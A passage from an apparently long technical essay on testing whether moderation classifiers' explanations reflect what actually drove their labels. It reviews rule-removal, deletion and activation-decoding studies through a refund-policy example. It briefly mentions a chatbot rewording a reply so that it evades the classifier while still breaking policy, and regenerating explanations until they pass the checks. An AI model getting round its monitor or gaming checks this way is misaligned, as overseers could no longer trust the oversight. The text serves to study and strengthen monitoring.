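- The reason must be a complete sentence within the word limit.

The second output fails on the quote and on length. The collarbone explanation would fail too, because its list of five adjectives doesn't appear in the message as a continuous phrase.

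When an explanation fails a check, the software can use the prepared message for the rule number instead, if that number is valid. It could let the classifier try once more, but it shouldn't keep generating explanations until one passes. Repeated attempts would select for text that satisfies the checks, and the shop would lose the warning that the classifier had trouble explaining its label.

Code like this can't check whether the reason was in the rule. In another of YuFeng-XGuard's examples, an operator bans the sale of goods including wildlife and hunting tools, and a user asks for marketing ideas for a mousetrap that also catches weasels. The explanation cites wildlife protection laws "in many jurisdictions" and possible licensing requirements, but the operator's rule mentions neither. A seller who wanted to appeal would have to argue about laws that weren't in the rule. The classifier's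 instructions should limit it to the wording of the rule, and a moderator should read a sample of explanations to see whether it complies.

### Explanations that contradict the label

Some explanations argue against their own label. Nghiem and colleagues looked for this by giving GPT-4o-mini each label and explanation and asking whether the explanation supported the label. It found contradictions in 0.4% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the model, its training and the dataset. One of the researchers judged 150 of the pairs independently and agreed with GPT-4o-mini almost every time. The contradictions took several forms:

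- A model based on Llama described a post as an attack on gay people that met the definition of hate speech, then labelled it "Normal".
- A model based on T5 began by saying that a post should count as "Not Hate" and ended by saying that it did not meet the criteria for "Not Hate".
- In a task with finer categories, the Llama model explained how a post used irony to mock the idea of a border wall, then gave the label for threats instead of the one for irony.

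Contradictions were more common after a model trained on explanations the other model had written for known labels. The rate rose in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points.

These models wrote the explanation before the label, so the figures don't directly apply to label-first output, and an operator would have to measure its own rate. In a label-first system, a contradiction might look like "Violation, rule 2. The order is from last Tuesday, so the shop allows a refund." The software should send this case to a moderator instead of hiding the text, because the explanation is right and the label is wrong.

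Nghiem and colleagues recommend a small model that checks for contradictions and alerts moderators when there are too many. It would add little to the cost of the shop's other checks, but its task is narrow. In their test, GPT-4o-mini didn't receive the post, so it could judge only whether the explanation fitted the label, and an explanation with invented facts could pass.

So could one that stretches the rule. Suppose the shop's classifier flags the refund for last Tuesday's order and writes:

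> Rule: 2
> Quote: "from last Tuesday"; "I'll refund it today"
> Reason: The reply promises a refund without first confirming that the order is within the 60-day limit.

The rule exists, both quotes are exact, the sentence is short and it supports the label. But rule 2 doesn't require the bot to confirm anything. The bot would check the date, find nothing wrong and send the same reply, which the classifier would block again. The shop can prevent this particular mistake by having its software look up the order's age and send any rule 2 violation on an order of 60 days or less to a moderator.

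## Recovering an explanation from the classifier's internal state

A larger language model asked to explain the shop's label receives the same input whether the classifier applies the 60-day limit or flags every refund. An explanation decoder also receives the classifier's internal state. Its explanation comes from

D(e | x, h)

where D is the decoder's probability, e the explanation, x the policy and message, and h the vectors that the classifier computed on the way to its label. The two classifiers would produce different vectors for the refund message, so the decoder could write a different explanation for each.

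But a decoder that receives both x and h can ignore h and judge the message afresh, in which case its text explains its own judgment rather than the classifier's.

### Three claims that need separate tests

Suppose a decoder writes, "The bot promised a refund on an order more than 60 days old." An operator who presents this as the classifier's reason is making three claims:

- The state influences the label. If the shop replaced the vectors with those from a harmless message, the label should move towards "pass".
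- The text can be decoded from the state. If the shop kept the message and changed only the vectors, the decoder's text should change.
- The text describes the influence. If the shop removed only the information about the order's age from the vectors, the label should change.

For the classifier that flags every refund, the first two claims could be true and the last one false. The word "March" is in its input, so its vectors may well contain the date, and a decoder could recover it correctly even though the date has no effect on the label.

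### How REALGUARD trains its decoder

Liu and colleagues began with a classifier that writes a reasoning trace in three parts, one for each question it answers: whether the request is harmful, whether the AI refused, and whether the reply is harmful. During training they replaced the written parts (c) with vectors (H), one part at a time:

1. H₁, c₂, c₃
2. H₁, H₂, c₃
3. H₁, H₂, H₃

At each H, the model feeds its latest vector back in as its next input, much as LPG does. The finished classifier writes no reasoning and updates its vector up to six times, stopping earlier if the probability of an end-of-reasoning token exceeds 0.7. The largest version, with eight billion parameters, averaged 1.61 updates per message.

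The explanation decoder is a separate language model with one billion parameters. Its input is

u = [q; x; P(sg(H))]

Here q indicates which of the three questions to explain, x is the text of the conversation, and P is a small network that converts the classifier's vectors into a form the decoder can use. The function sg (stop-gradient) leaves the vectors unchanged but blocks the training signal from reaching the classifier, so training the decoder updates only the decoder and P. An operator can therefore add or retrain the decoder without changing any labels, and the classifier does not learn to produce vectors that lead to attractive explanations.

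The decoder learns what to write from the written traces in the original training data, which a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, cut down to the sentences needed to support the correct labels. These shortened traces give good reasons for the labels, but nobody checked whether the classifier relied on those reasons.

### What the vectors add to the text

Liu and colleagues also trained decoders that received only the conversation or only the vectors. Qwen3.5-27B then judged the explanations:

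| Decoder's input | Acceptable explanations | Label recovery, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text and vectors, 8-billion classifier | 87.73% | 83.86% |
| Text and vectors, 3-billion classifier | 86.45% | 83.87% |
| Text only | 83.75% | 82.25% |
| Vectors only, 8-billion classifier | 58.95% | 82.07% |
| Vectors only, 3-billion classifier | 38.13% | 81.42% |

The text-only decoder had no access to the classifier, yet the judge accepted 83.75% of its explanations. Adding the vectors raised the acceptance rate by 2.7 points for the smaller classifier and 4.0 for the larger one. So a small model that only reads the conversation can achieve most of the headline rate of 87.73%.

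The gain of up to four points is some evidence that the decoder uses the vectors, though it comes from representative training runs, not an average over several. But the decoder may get little more from the vectors than the classifier's label. An eight-billion-parameter classifier probably labels conversations more accurately than a one-billion-parameter decoder, so having its label would help the decoder write a sensible explanation. Giving a decoder the text and the label, without the vectors, would test this, but Liu and colleagues don't report doing so.

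The results with vectors alone are consistent with the same suspicion. The judge could usually work out the correct label from these explanations, but far fewer of them fit the conversation. The vectors seem to contain the label but only some of the conversation's details. Even the label-recovery scores may be too high, because the judge also saw the conversation and could have inferred some labels from it.

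"Acceptable" also has a narrow meaning here. The judge received the conversation and the explanation, but not the classifier's label. It accepted an explanation that was broadly consistent with the conversation and supported a judgement, and rejected one that focused on the wrong evidence. If the decoder truthfully reported that the shop's faulty classifier had reacted to "refund" and ignored the date, the judge might well reject that explanation. Label recovery compares the judge's answer with the correct label, so it also lowers the score of a decoder that accurately conveys a wrong decision.

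Human evaluators applied the same criteria to 386 explanations and agreed with Qwen3.5-27B about acceptability in 94.8% of cases. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for human evaluators in judging whether explanations are plausible.

In one published failure, a user asks, "Is digoxen fatal?", apparently meaning the heart drug digoxin. The assistant answers that it is not, although an overdose can kill. The classifier labels the reply harmless, and the decoder's explanation is that the reply "provides factual information without any negative implications".

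There is better evidence that REALGUARD's vectors influence its labels. On one set of harmful prompts, the classifier did better with four updates than with fewer, so the extra vectors must have changed some labels. A version of the largest classifier trained only on labels had an average F1 2.07 points lower. Liu and colleagues don't test whether the text describes this influence, and they acknowledge that an explanation's usefulness to reviewers doesn't show that it is causally faithful.

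### Rebuilding a teacher's reasoning

LR-GUARD, by Islam and colleagues, ties the explanation more closely to the classifier. Its teacher, ARBITER, writes a safe case, an unsafe case and a comparison before its label. LR-GUARD instead appends 32 learned tokens to the prompt, with eight for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the comparison. The tokens are the same for every prompt, but the vectors the model computes at their positions vary with the prompt. The model processes all 32 tokens in one forward pass, in which each group can draw on the groups before it, and then writes the label and any unsafe phrases.

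The underlying language model stays frozen. Islam and colleagues train two adapters, which are small sets of added weights. One produces the label. The other stays off until somebody asks for an explanation, then writes out whichever of ARBITER's three stages the operator requests. The training minimises

L = L(teacher) + L(label) + L(reconstruction)

- L(teacher) measures how far the vectors for each stage are from the teacher's vectors for the written version, and how far the label probabilities are from the teacher's. When the teacher gets a label wrong, the training ignores its label and its comparison, and gives the other two stages a quarter of their usual weight.
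- L(label) is the error in the label and the marked phrases.
- L(reconstruction) is the error in reproducing the teacher's text.

In REALGUARD, a stop-gradient prevents the decoder's errors from updating the classifier. In LR-GUARD, the reconstruction errors also adjust the classifier's adapter and the 32 tokens, so the same vectors have to support both the label and the explanation. This should make the explanation easier to decode, but it doesn't ensure that the label depends on what the explanation mentions, because the model could store the information for the explanation in one part of its vectors and compute the label from another.

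The reconstructed text closely resembles ARBITER's, with average semantic similarity ranging from 0.83 to 0.89 (the maximum is 1) across three training datasets and three test sets. But the second adapter reads the model's stored computation for the whole prompt as well as for the 32 tokens, and a model trained on thousands of ARBITER's traces might write something similar from the prompt alone. Islam and colleagues report no results without the tokens, so we can't tell from the similarity scores how much of the text comes from the tokens.

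One annotator compared 100 reconstructions with the originals, half of them for safe prompts and half for unsafe ones:

| Check | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Safe case keeps its meaning | 89% |
| Unsafe case keeps its meaning | 95% |
| Comparison keeps its meaning | 84% |
| All three keep their meaning | 72% |
| Comparison agrees with LR-GUARD's label | 85% |

The last row matters most to an operator: in 15 of the 100 examples, the reconstructed comparison did not agree with the label it was supposed to explain. Better reconstruction wouldn't necessarily help, because LR-GUARD sometimes gives a different label from its teacher, ARBITER. In those cases, even a perfect copy of ARBITER's reasoning would support a label that LR-GUARD didn't give. The shop would have to check each reconstruction against the label and send any mismatch to a moderator.

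It would also need new training data, because neither REALGUARD nor LR-GUARD has been trained to apply a refund limit. REALGUARD answers three fixed questions about safety, and LR-GUARD checks for harmful, illegal, abusive or dangerous requests.

### Swapping states between prompts

Islam and colleagues tested directly whether LR-GUARD's vectors influence its labels. They replaced one prompt's vectors at all 32 positions, in every layer, with those from another prompt of similar length that LR-GUARD had labelled correctly. They then measured the change in the probability of the first prompt's correct label.

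That probability rose on average when both prompts had the same correct label, and generally fell when the donor prompt had the opposite label. Since the first prompt's text hadn't changed, the swapped vectors must have caused the difference, which is good evidence that the state influences the label.

The swap reveals little about what in the state has this effect. The researchers swapped all three groups of vectors together, so the result can't show whether the safe case, the unsafe case or the comparison mattered. The vectors could work just by carrying a general "unsafe" signal. In a version of LR-GUARD for the shop, vectors from a reply that leaked an address might keep the refund message's label at "violation", although the two violations have nothing in common.

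The experiment also measured only label probabilities, not the text that LR-GUARD would have reconstructed after a swap. A simple extension would keep the refund message in place, insert the vectors from the leaked address and ask for an explanation. Any text about an address would have come from the vectors, while text about a refund would suggest that the second adapter mostly rereads the message.

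### An explainer that tracks the classifier

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) explains the decisions of existing classifiers that judge an image and text together, including classifiers of offensive memes, without changing the classifiers. Its explainer uses a small language model, GPT-2, which receives the classifier's vector in place of its first token and has no other access to the meme. If the explanation gets an unusual detail right, the detail probably came from the vector.

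GPT-2 learns to write explanations from examples written by people or, for the memes, from manually checked examples written by GPT-4o. To keep GPT-2 consistent with the classifier, the researchers added a copy of the classifier's final layers that reads GPT-2's output and must arrive at the same label. They also used interchange interventions, which take the values of some neurons from a run on one input and insert them into a run on another. They did this in both the original layers and the copy. Training penalises any difference between the resulting label probabilities, so the copy learns to react to internal changes as the original does.

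To test the explainer, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues altered the classifier's vector until its label changed, then checked whether the explainer's label changed too. Their composite score combines this agreement with the share of outputs that contained a usable label. The results for memes, out of 100, were:

| Classifier | Trained on explanations only | Label matching added | Full CAuSE |
|---|---|---|---|
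| CLIP+MFB | 18.2 | 10.5 | 52.7 |
| VisualBERT | 38.9 | 40.7 | 51.5 |
| FLAVA | 4.5 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 55.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 |

CAuSE did best for three of the four classifiers, in one case by less than half a point. The score compares only labels, so in the explanation "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes", only "offensive" counts. The copied layers receive a sum of GPT-2's output over the whole sentence, so they too could take the label from that one word and leave the rest unconstrained. For one offensive meme, the reference explanation cited hatred of Jews, while CAuSE's cited negative stereotypes of Muslims. CAuSE's explanation still counted as agreeing with the classifier because it had the right label.

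In a more encouraging example, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a storm was going on in a picture, and CAuSE explained, "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this exposes a shortcut. It may, and one could check by showing the classifier a black-and-white picture of a calm day.

One CAuSE experiment did evaluate the reasons themselves. LIME identified the words and image regions that most affected VisualBERT's decisions, and a multimodal language model ranked the explanations by how well they reflected those features and the label. On memes, CAuSE averaged 1.08 points, against 0.98 and 0.93 for its two simpler versions. The advantage is slight and depends on both LIME and the judge being right, but of the three systems' experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether the explanation describes what influenced the classifier.

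### Decoders for language models in general

Outside moderation, researchers have run more of the missing controls. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) that a model that reads the text often does as well as a decoder that reads the vectors. On questions such as which currency a country has, a trained decoder for Llama 3.1 answered 64% correctly from the vectors, and the ordinary model answered 64% correctly from the text. For Ministral, the decoder answered 61% correctly and the ordinary model 68%.

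Li and colleagues then trained a model on facts about invented people. Decoders that hadn't learned these facts answered none of the questions about them correctly. In the reverse experiment, the decoder had learned the facts and the model under study hadn't, so a faithful decoder should have had nothing to report. One decoder still answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these could be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but Li and colleagues conclude that decoders often report what they learned in their own training. A decoder that has learned the shop's policy could likewise write "more than 60 days old" without getting it from the classifier's internal state.

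The decoder in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) turns a single vector from a model's internal state into text without access to the source or the question. Another model then answers questions from that text alone, so a person can inspect what the decoder recovered before anyone builds an explanation on it. Training rewarded the decoder for preserving the gist, the details, and any names and numbers. On short passages read by Llama 3.1, the best version scored 0.625 out of 1 for gist and 0.623 for detail, compared with 0.454 and 0.531 for the strongest earlier method. It still loses over a third of the details, which might easily include the month of an order.

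Decoding can sometimes bring out information that a model doesn't give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the language model Qwen3-8B about a writer's native language, a blogger's age and the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from decoded descriptions of its own vectors than from the documents. This supports the claim that text can be decoded from a state. Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did much better from the documents alone, so an operator who only wants to know more about a message may be better off having a stronger model read it.

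The decoder in that experiment was a natural language autoencoder, a method from Anthropic. One model turns a vector into text, a second turns the text back into a vector, and training rewards a close match between the two vectors. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a match shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the vector. The text can still be wrong about what the vector does in the model.

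Individual claims in an explanation may not affect its reconstruction score. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims in one published decoder's explanations, one at a time. The original explanations scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction, and only about 2% of the changes lowered the score noticeably. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses some claims that matter, but the score still depended mostly on the gist. Longer training is not a simple fix. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that it made explanations better at predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

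### Asking what would have happened otherwise

If the date led to the label, a different date could have led to a different label. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether decoded text contains this kind of causal information. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 30 multiple-choice questions with a square beside each correct answer, then one with a square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to determine from the decoded text whether the square had caused the mistake.

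The judge's results improved early in the decoder's training, but neither more training nor a better decoder improved them further. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several methods of reading a model's vectors were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. They suggest that the vectors may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If that holds for classifiers, the state behind the refund label could contain "March" and "violation" but no information about whether an order from last Tuesday would have received the same label.

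The surest way to find out is to change the classifier's internal state and see whether the label changes. Šekrst and Geld describe an example in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Part of the model's internal state appeared to represent Texas. When the researchers replaced it with the corresponding part for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The equivalent test for the shop would be to replace the part of the internal state that represents an old order with the part for a recent one, without changing the message. The label should then change from "violation" to "pass" if the classifier applies the limit, and stay the same if it flags every refund.

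Šekrst and Geld note that this sort of analysis takes a lot of human work for each prompt, so the shop could manage it for a handful of disputed cases at most. Changing the date in the message itself takes a few seconds and doesn't require access to the vectors.

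## Testing whether the cited rule and words drove the label

When an explanation cites a rule or marks some words, the shop can test it by deleting them and running the classifier again. If rule 2 was the reason for the refund label, the label should change when the shop deletes rule 2 from the policy. If "from March" and "I'll refund it today" were the reason, the score should fall when the shop deletes those words. An operator can run these tests on any classifier that accepts a changed input and returns a score, without access to its internal state.

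### Deleting the marked words, then keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations that mark words, defined two measures:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without s)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(s alone)

Here x is the message, s is the set of marked words, and p is the probability the classifier assigns to the label it gave the full message. Good marks have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low number means the marked words are enough to support the label.

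For the refund message, invented scores might be:

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Your order is from March, but I'll refund it today. | 0.94 |
| Your order is, but | 0.21 |
| from March I'll refund it today | 0.80 |

Removing the marked words lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.21, so comprehensiveness is 0.73. Keeping only the marked words lowers it from 0.94 to 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.14. Comprehensiveness is negative when the classifier becomes more confident without the marked words, which would be odd if they were the reason for its label.

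Deleting almost anything from a ten-word message will change the score, so a drop of 0.73 needs a baseline. The usual control deletes the same number of words at random, several times, and averages the results. Suppose 20 random deletions of six words lower the score by an average of 0.44, to 0.50. Deleting the marked words then lowers the score by 0.29 more than deleting random words does. This control is strict here, since any six of the ten words include at least two marked ones. In a longer message, the shop can draw the random words from the unmarked text, preferably as phrases of the same length as the marked ones.

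DeYoung and colleagues ran such a control on a classifier of film reviews. They ranked the words in each review by importance, deleted between 1% and 50% of them in that order, and averaged the drops. They also measured how well each ranking agreed with the words people had marked, on a scale with a maximum of 1:

| Words ranked by | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
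| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights, which a model uses to combine information from different words, agreed best with people. But the classifier depended more on the words LIME picked, which agreed with people hardly better than chance. An operator who chose among the three methods by their agreement with moderators would have chosen the one whose words the classifier depended on least.

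### Marks that do nothing, and causes the test misses

A good result for a whole span doesn't show that every part of it mattered. The shop's other imagined classifier flags every promise of a refund. Without the six marked words, its score might fall to 0.07, and with those words alone it might be 0.93. That gives a comprehensiveness of 0.87 and a sufficiency of 0.01. Both are better than the results for the classifier that applies the 60-day limit, even though "from March" had no influence on the label.

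The shop can find this out by deleting only that phrase. It should also report how many words each explanation marks, because a classifier that marked the entire message would get a perfect sufficiency score of zero without showing the reader which words mattered.

Deleting one phrase at a time can miss repeated evidence, such as two promises of a refund, so the shop should also delete phrases together before concluding that one of them had no effect.

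Islam and colleagues tested ARBITER by taking prompts it had correctly labelled unsafe and deleting the first phrase it cited, then the first two, the first three, and finally all of them. The probability of "unsafe" started at 0.99. Across nine combinations of training and test data, deleting the first phrase lowered it by between 0.12 and 0.53, and deleting every cited phrase lowered it by between 0.44 and 0.81. In the combination where deleting every cited phrase had the least effect, the probability was still 0.56, so other words in those prompts must have been enough to keep many of the labels at "unsafe".

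Islam and colleagues take the drops as evidence that the phrases are faithful. The drops provide some evidence, but the experiment had no random deletions for comparison. Removing the harmful words from a harmful prompt tends to make it harmless, so any accurate classifier should become less confident. ARBITER also writes out its reasoning before the label, so the result doesn't apply to a classifier in direct-inference mode.

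### Broken sentences

The refund example shows that the broken sentences left by deletion can distort a score. When the shop deleted words one at a time, removing "refund" alone lowered the score to 0.12, but removing six words, including "refund", left it at 0.21. Less evidence should not give a higher score, so part of the 0.21 probably comes from the broken text "Your order is, but".

Replacing words usually works better than deleting them. If the shop changes "from March" to "from last Tuesday", the sentence stays natural and the correct label is known: the rules allow that refund, so a classifier that applies the limit should pass it. Replacement takes more care because someone has to choose words that change only the fact being tested.

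Another remedy is to retrain the classifier on messages with gaps, so that such messages are no longer unfamiliar input. DeYoung and colleagues mention a method that retrains the model for each fraction of words deleted, but chose to reuse the existing model. Retraining wouldn't explain why the shop's existing classifier flagged the message, because it would produce a different classifier.

A gentler test disturbs every word a little, in proportion to its weight, instead of deleting some words. Muscato and colleagues measured hate-speech classifiers both ways. For one classifier of English posts, sufficiency was close to zero with deletion and 0.28 with the gentler test. Scores from the two tests therefore can't be compared, and a supplier who quotes a sufficiency figure should state which test it used.

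### Deleting the cited rule

The rule-removal test leaves the message alone and changes the policy. For the refund message it goes like this:

1. Run the classifier with all three rules and record the label, the score and the cited rule.
2. Delete rule 2 and keep rules 1 and 3.
3. Work out the correct label under the shortened policy. Here it is "pass", because neither medical advice nor another customer's details are involved.
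4. Run the classifier again and check whether it now passes the message.
5. As a control, restore rule 2, delete rule 1 and check that the label stays at "violation".

Deleting rule 2 moves rule 3 up to second place, which could affect the result by itself. The shop can avoid this by replacing rule 2 with a harmless rule, such as "Answer in English."

Removal shows whether the classifier needs the rule, but not whether it takes in what the rule requires. A classifier might notice that rule 2 mentions refunds and then flag every refund, ignoring the number of days. It would pass the removal test. To catch it, the shop has to edit the rule so that the correct label changes, for example by raising the limit from 60 days to 365. The invented scores below are for three classifiers that all flag the original message:

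| Policy | Correct label | Applies the limit | Flags refunds if a rule mentions them | Flags every refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | violation | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Rule 2 deleted | pass | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Limit raised to 365 days | pass | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Rule 1 deleted | violation | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Only the edited limit distinguishes the first classifier from the second. An explanation that mentions the order's age would be faithful for the first classifier but misleading for the other two.

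Step 3 is easy to forget when an operator uses software to edit hundreds of rules. *SingGuard* (2026) creates training data for a classifier that has to follow changing policies by widening rules, narrowing them, adding exemptions or changing their priority. It works out the correct label again after each change instead of copying the old one. Labels in a test set need to be worked out again in the same way.

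### When the label should stay

Sometimes a classifier is right to keep flagging a message after the cited rule is deleted, because the message also breaks another rule. Suppose the shop also has a rule against promising money without a supervisor's approval, and the bot had no approval. The refund message then breaks two rules, so deleting rule 2 should change the cited rule but leave the label at "violation". The same applies to nearly all the SafePyramid conversations from Zhang and colleagues, which typically break several rules each.

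The shop can restrict the test to messages that a moderator has confirmed as breaking exactly one rule, or delete every rule a message breaks at the same time. Both methods depend on someone having found every rule that applies. With a long policy, moderators will miss some overlaps, and a few labels that don't change will be correct because another rule still applies. If the shop's moderators read 30 of the unchanged labels and find that another rule covers six, the shop can estimate that this is true of about a fifth of the unchanged labels and correct the result accordingly.

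### What rule removal showed about DynaGuard

Li and colleagues, who built LPG, ran the removal test on three other models. They took messages that broke at least one rule, deleted only the broken rules, and counted how often the label changed to safe as it should:

- Qwen3-4B, a general language model: 64%
- The same model with written reasoning: 82%
- DynaGuard-8B, the only specialised classifier of the three: 36%

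DynaGuard did depend on having some policy. When Li and colleagues removed every rule, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points across the three models, because the models labelled nearly everything safe. But when they deleted only the rule that a message broke, DynaGuard still flagged most of those messages. An explanation citing the deleted rule's subject would have been wrong about what those labels depended on.

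Before relying on the 36%, we need to know what it is a percentage of. Consider two invented classifiers, each tested on 100 confirmed violations:

| | Flags most violations | Flags few |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged under the full policy | 90 | 10 |
| Of those, passed after rule removal | 60 | 9 |
| Passed, as a share of those flagged | 67% | 90% |
| Passed after removal, as a share of all 100 | 70% | 99% |
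| Both labels correct, as a share of all 100 | 60% | 9% |

The classifier on the right is nearly useless, but it looks better on two of the three percentages. The score in the last row avoids this problem. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses the same kind of score. It tests the same image under two policies that require different labels and counts the pair only if the model gets both right.

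Li and colleagues describe their figure as a share of samples in the unsafe subset, which could mean all the violations or only those the model had flagged. They don't name the dataset, but their F1 scores for the full policy match those for their altered version of DynaBench, and the accuracies fit its 543 cases. From these scores, we estimate that Qwen3-4B caught about 37 violations, its reasoning version about 117, and DynaGuard about 100. The set must therefore contain at least 117 violations, of which Qwen3-4B flagged at most 32%. The 64% reported as changing from flagged to safe for Qwen3-4B can't be a share of all the violations, so the percentages are probably shares of the violations each model had flagged.

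On that reading, Qwen3-4B got both labels right in about 24 cases, its reasoning version in 96 and DynaGuard in 36. DynaGuard no longer comes last, because Qwen3-4B missed most of the violations. But the share of flagged messages, on which DynaGuard did badly, is more relevant for judging explanations, because only flagged messages get an explanation.

It is also unclear which mode DynaGuard was running in. Li and colleagues call it a non-reasoning classifier, but the eight-billion-parameter version took 1,091 milliseconds per case on the altered DynaBench and 1,501 on GuardSet-X, while the four-billion version took 242 and 222. Doubling a model's size doesn't normally make it five to seven times slower, so the larger version may have been writing more than a label. If it wrote a reasoning trace first, the 36% doesn't measure direct inference. Operators who use DynaGuard should repeat the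 test with the opening tag they use in production.

Finally, Li and colleagues were arguing for a rival system. They used these results as evidence that existing classifiers don't follow the rules they receive, but they did not report the same removal test for LPG.

### The same test on LPG

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, ran it. They gave LPG 200 cases that each broke one rule, together with that rule and four unrelated ones. LPG flagged 182 of the cases. They then changed the policy:

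| Change to the policy | Correct result | LPG's result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the broken rule, keep the other four | pass | 44.5% passed |
| Delete all the rules | pass | 44.5% passed |
| Replace the broken rule with a version that permits the conduct | pass | 7.1% passed |
| Put the rules in a different order | no change | 92.5% kept their label |
| Add more unrelated rules | no change | 2.7% wrongly changed to pass |

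More than half of the labels stayed "unsafe" even when LPG had no rules to apply. With the rule present, LPG cited its position correctly 91% to 95% of the time, a figure Li and colleagues hadn't published. That accuracy is useful to an operator who only wants to look up a prepared message. LPG can find the rule about refunds, but its label hardly depends on whether that rule forbids or allows the refund, so "flagged because the order is more than 60 days old" would usually be a false explanation of the label.

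The cases came from a benchmark designed to make guessing impossible. A version for the shop would use two policies and two messages. In one message the bot promises a refund on clothing bought 90 days ago, and in the other on furniture bought 90 days ago:

| Refund limit in the policy | Clothing | Furniture |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing 60 days, furniture 120 days | violation | pass |
| Clothing 120 days, furniture 60 days | pass | violation |

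Each policy leads to one violation and one pass, and so does each message. To get all four labels right without guessing, a classifier must find the limit for that kind of product and compare it with the order's age. Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 such sets about topics such as data protection and bank accounts. LPG got all four labels right in 1.0% of the sets, compared with the 6.25% expected from random guessing. It flagged most of the violations, but it gave permitted cases scores almost as high as those for violations.

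This is a demanding test, and all its rules use a numerical limit that depends on a category. LPG might do better with "No medical advice", which has no numbers to compare. The result is discouraging for rule 2 because that rule also depends on a number. It strengthens the case for letting ordinary software calculate the order's age.

Sadhu and colleagues propose their own detector, which reads a language model's internal state, and report that it fails in the same way. This makes it less likely that they chose the test to favour it. They also include Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard among the classifiers whose accuracy doesn't depend on the rule. But these two apply fixed categories and never received the rule in the experiment, so their failure is no evidence about classifiers like the shop's.

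Sadhu and colleagues also found that a simple model could separate violations from permitted cases in DynaBench by counting words in the conversations, without reading any policy. Given one of each, it scored the violation higher 98% of the time. LPG did so 68% of the time with the correct policy, 69% with a policy from an unrelated case and 91% with no policy. The long policies apparently left too little room for the conversation in LPG's input. High accuracy on a set like this is no evidence that a classifier reads the rules, so an operator should try a word-counting model on its own test messages before trusting them.

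### Shuffling the rules

Reordering the rules should not change the label, unless the policy gives earlier rules priority. The cited number should change to match the rule's new position. If rule 2 moves to third place, the correct output for the refund message becomes "violation, rule 3". A classifier that still answers "rule 2" has probably learned that position 2 is a common answer.

Li and colleagues shuffled the rules for 2,000 cases from GuardSet-X and recorded how often the labels were correct, and how often a case kept the same label across the different orders:

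| Classifier | Correct, original order | Correct, shuffled | Same label across orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B, which also reasons in writing | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

Shuffling the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 points, the largest loss of the four. Part of its lead over Qwen3-4B in the original order evidently came from the rules' positions. GuardReasoner became more accurate after shuffling, but it labeled about a third of its cases inconsistently, which was the worst result in the table and would not have shown up in accuracy alone.

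The shuffling test also needs a control, because some classifiers choose their output partly at random. Li and colleagues note that the smaller DynaGuard has such sampling built in. Running the unshuffled policy twice shows how many labels change by chance. If 5% do, a consistency of 87% after shuffling is less concerning.

The test takes little compute and needs no new labels. It can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because a classifier that flags every refund would give the same label in every order.

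### Trying the remedy

The shop can test a change recommended in an explanation by making it and running the classifier again. For the refund message, the recommended changes are correcting the date if it is wrong or removing the promise, and each needs a separate test.

- Remove the promise: "Your order is from March, so it is past our 60-day refund limit."
- Correct the date, if the order record shows a recent one: "Your order is from last Tuesday, so I'll refund it today."

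The classifier that applies the limit should pass both. The one that flags every refund will probably pass the first, because the promise is gone, but block the second. If the shop had tested only the removal of the promise, it would have concluded that the explanation worked.

The new reply should differ from the old one only where the explanation recommends a change. If the bot rewrites the whole message, the new version may pass for an unrelated reason. For example, "Sorry, I can't help with that" would pass almost any policy. As a control, the shop can make an edit of similar size that the explanation doesn't recommend, such as adding a greeting. If that also changes the label to "pass", the classifier is unstable on this message, and the shop can't attribute the first pass to the recommended edit.

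Passing the classifier isn't enough either. Suppose the bot changes its reply to "Your order is from March, but you'll have your money back today." A classifier that reacts to the word "refund" might let this through, although it still breaks rule 2. A moderator therefore has to judge the new reply without knowing its label:

| New reply | Classifier passes it | Classifier blocks it |
|---|---|---|
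| Obeys the policy | The remedy worked | The explanation left out what the classifier objects to, or the classifier is wrong |
| Breaks the policy | The bot has learned a way round the classifier | The remedy was wrong or the bot didn't follow it |

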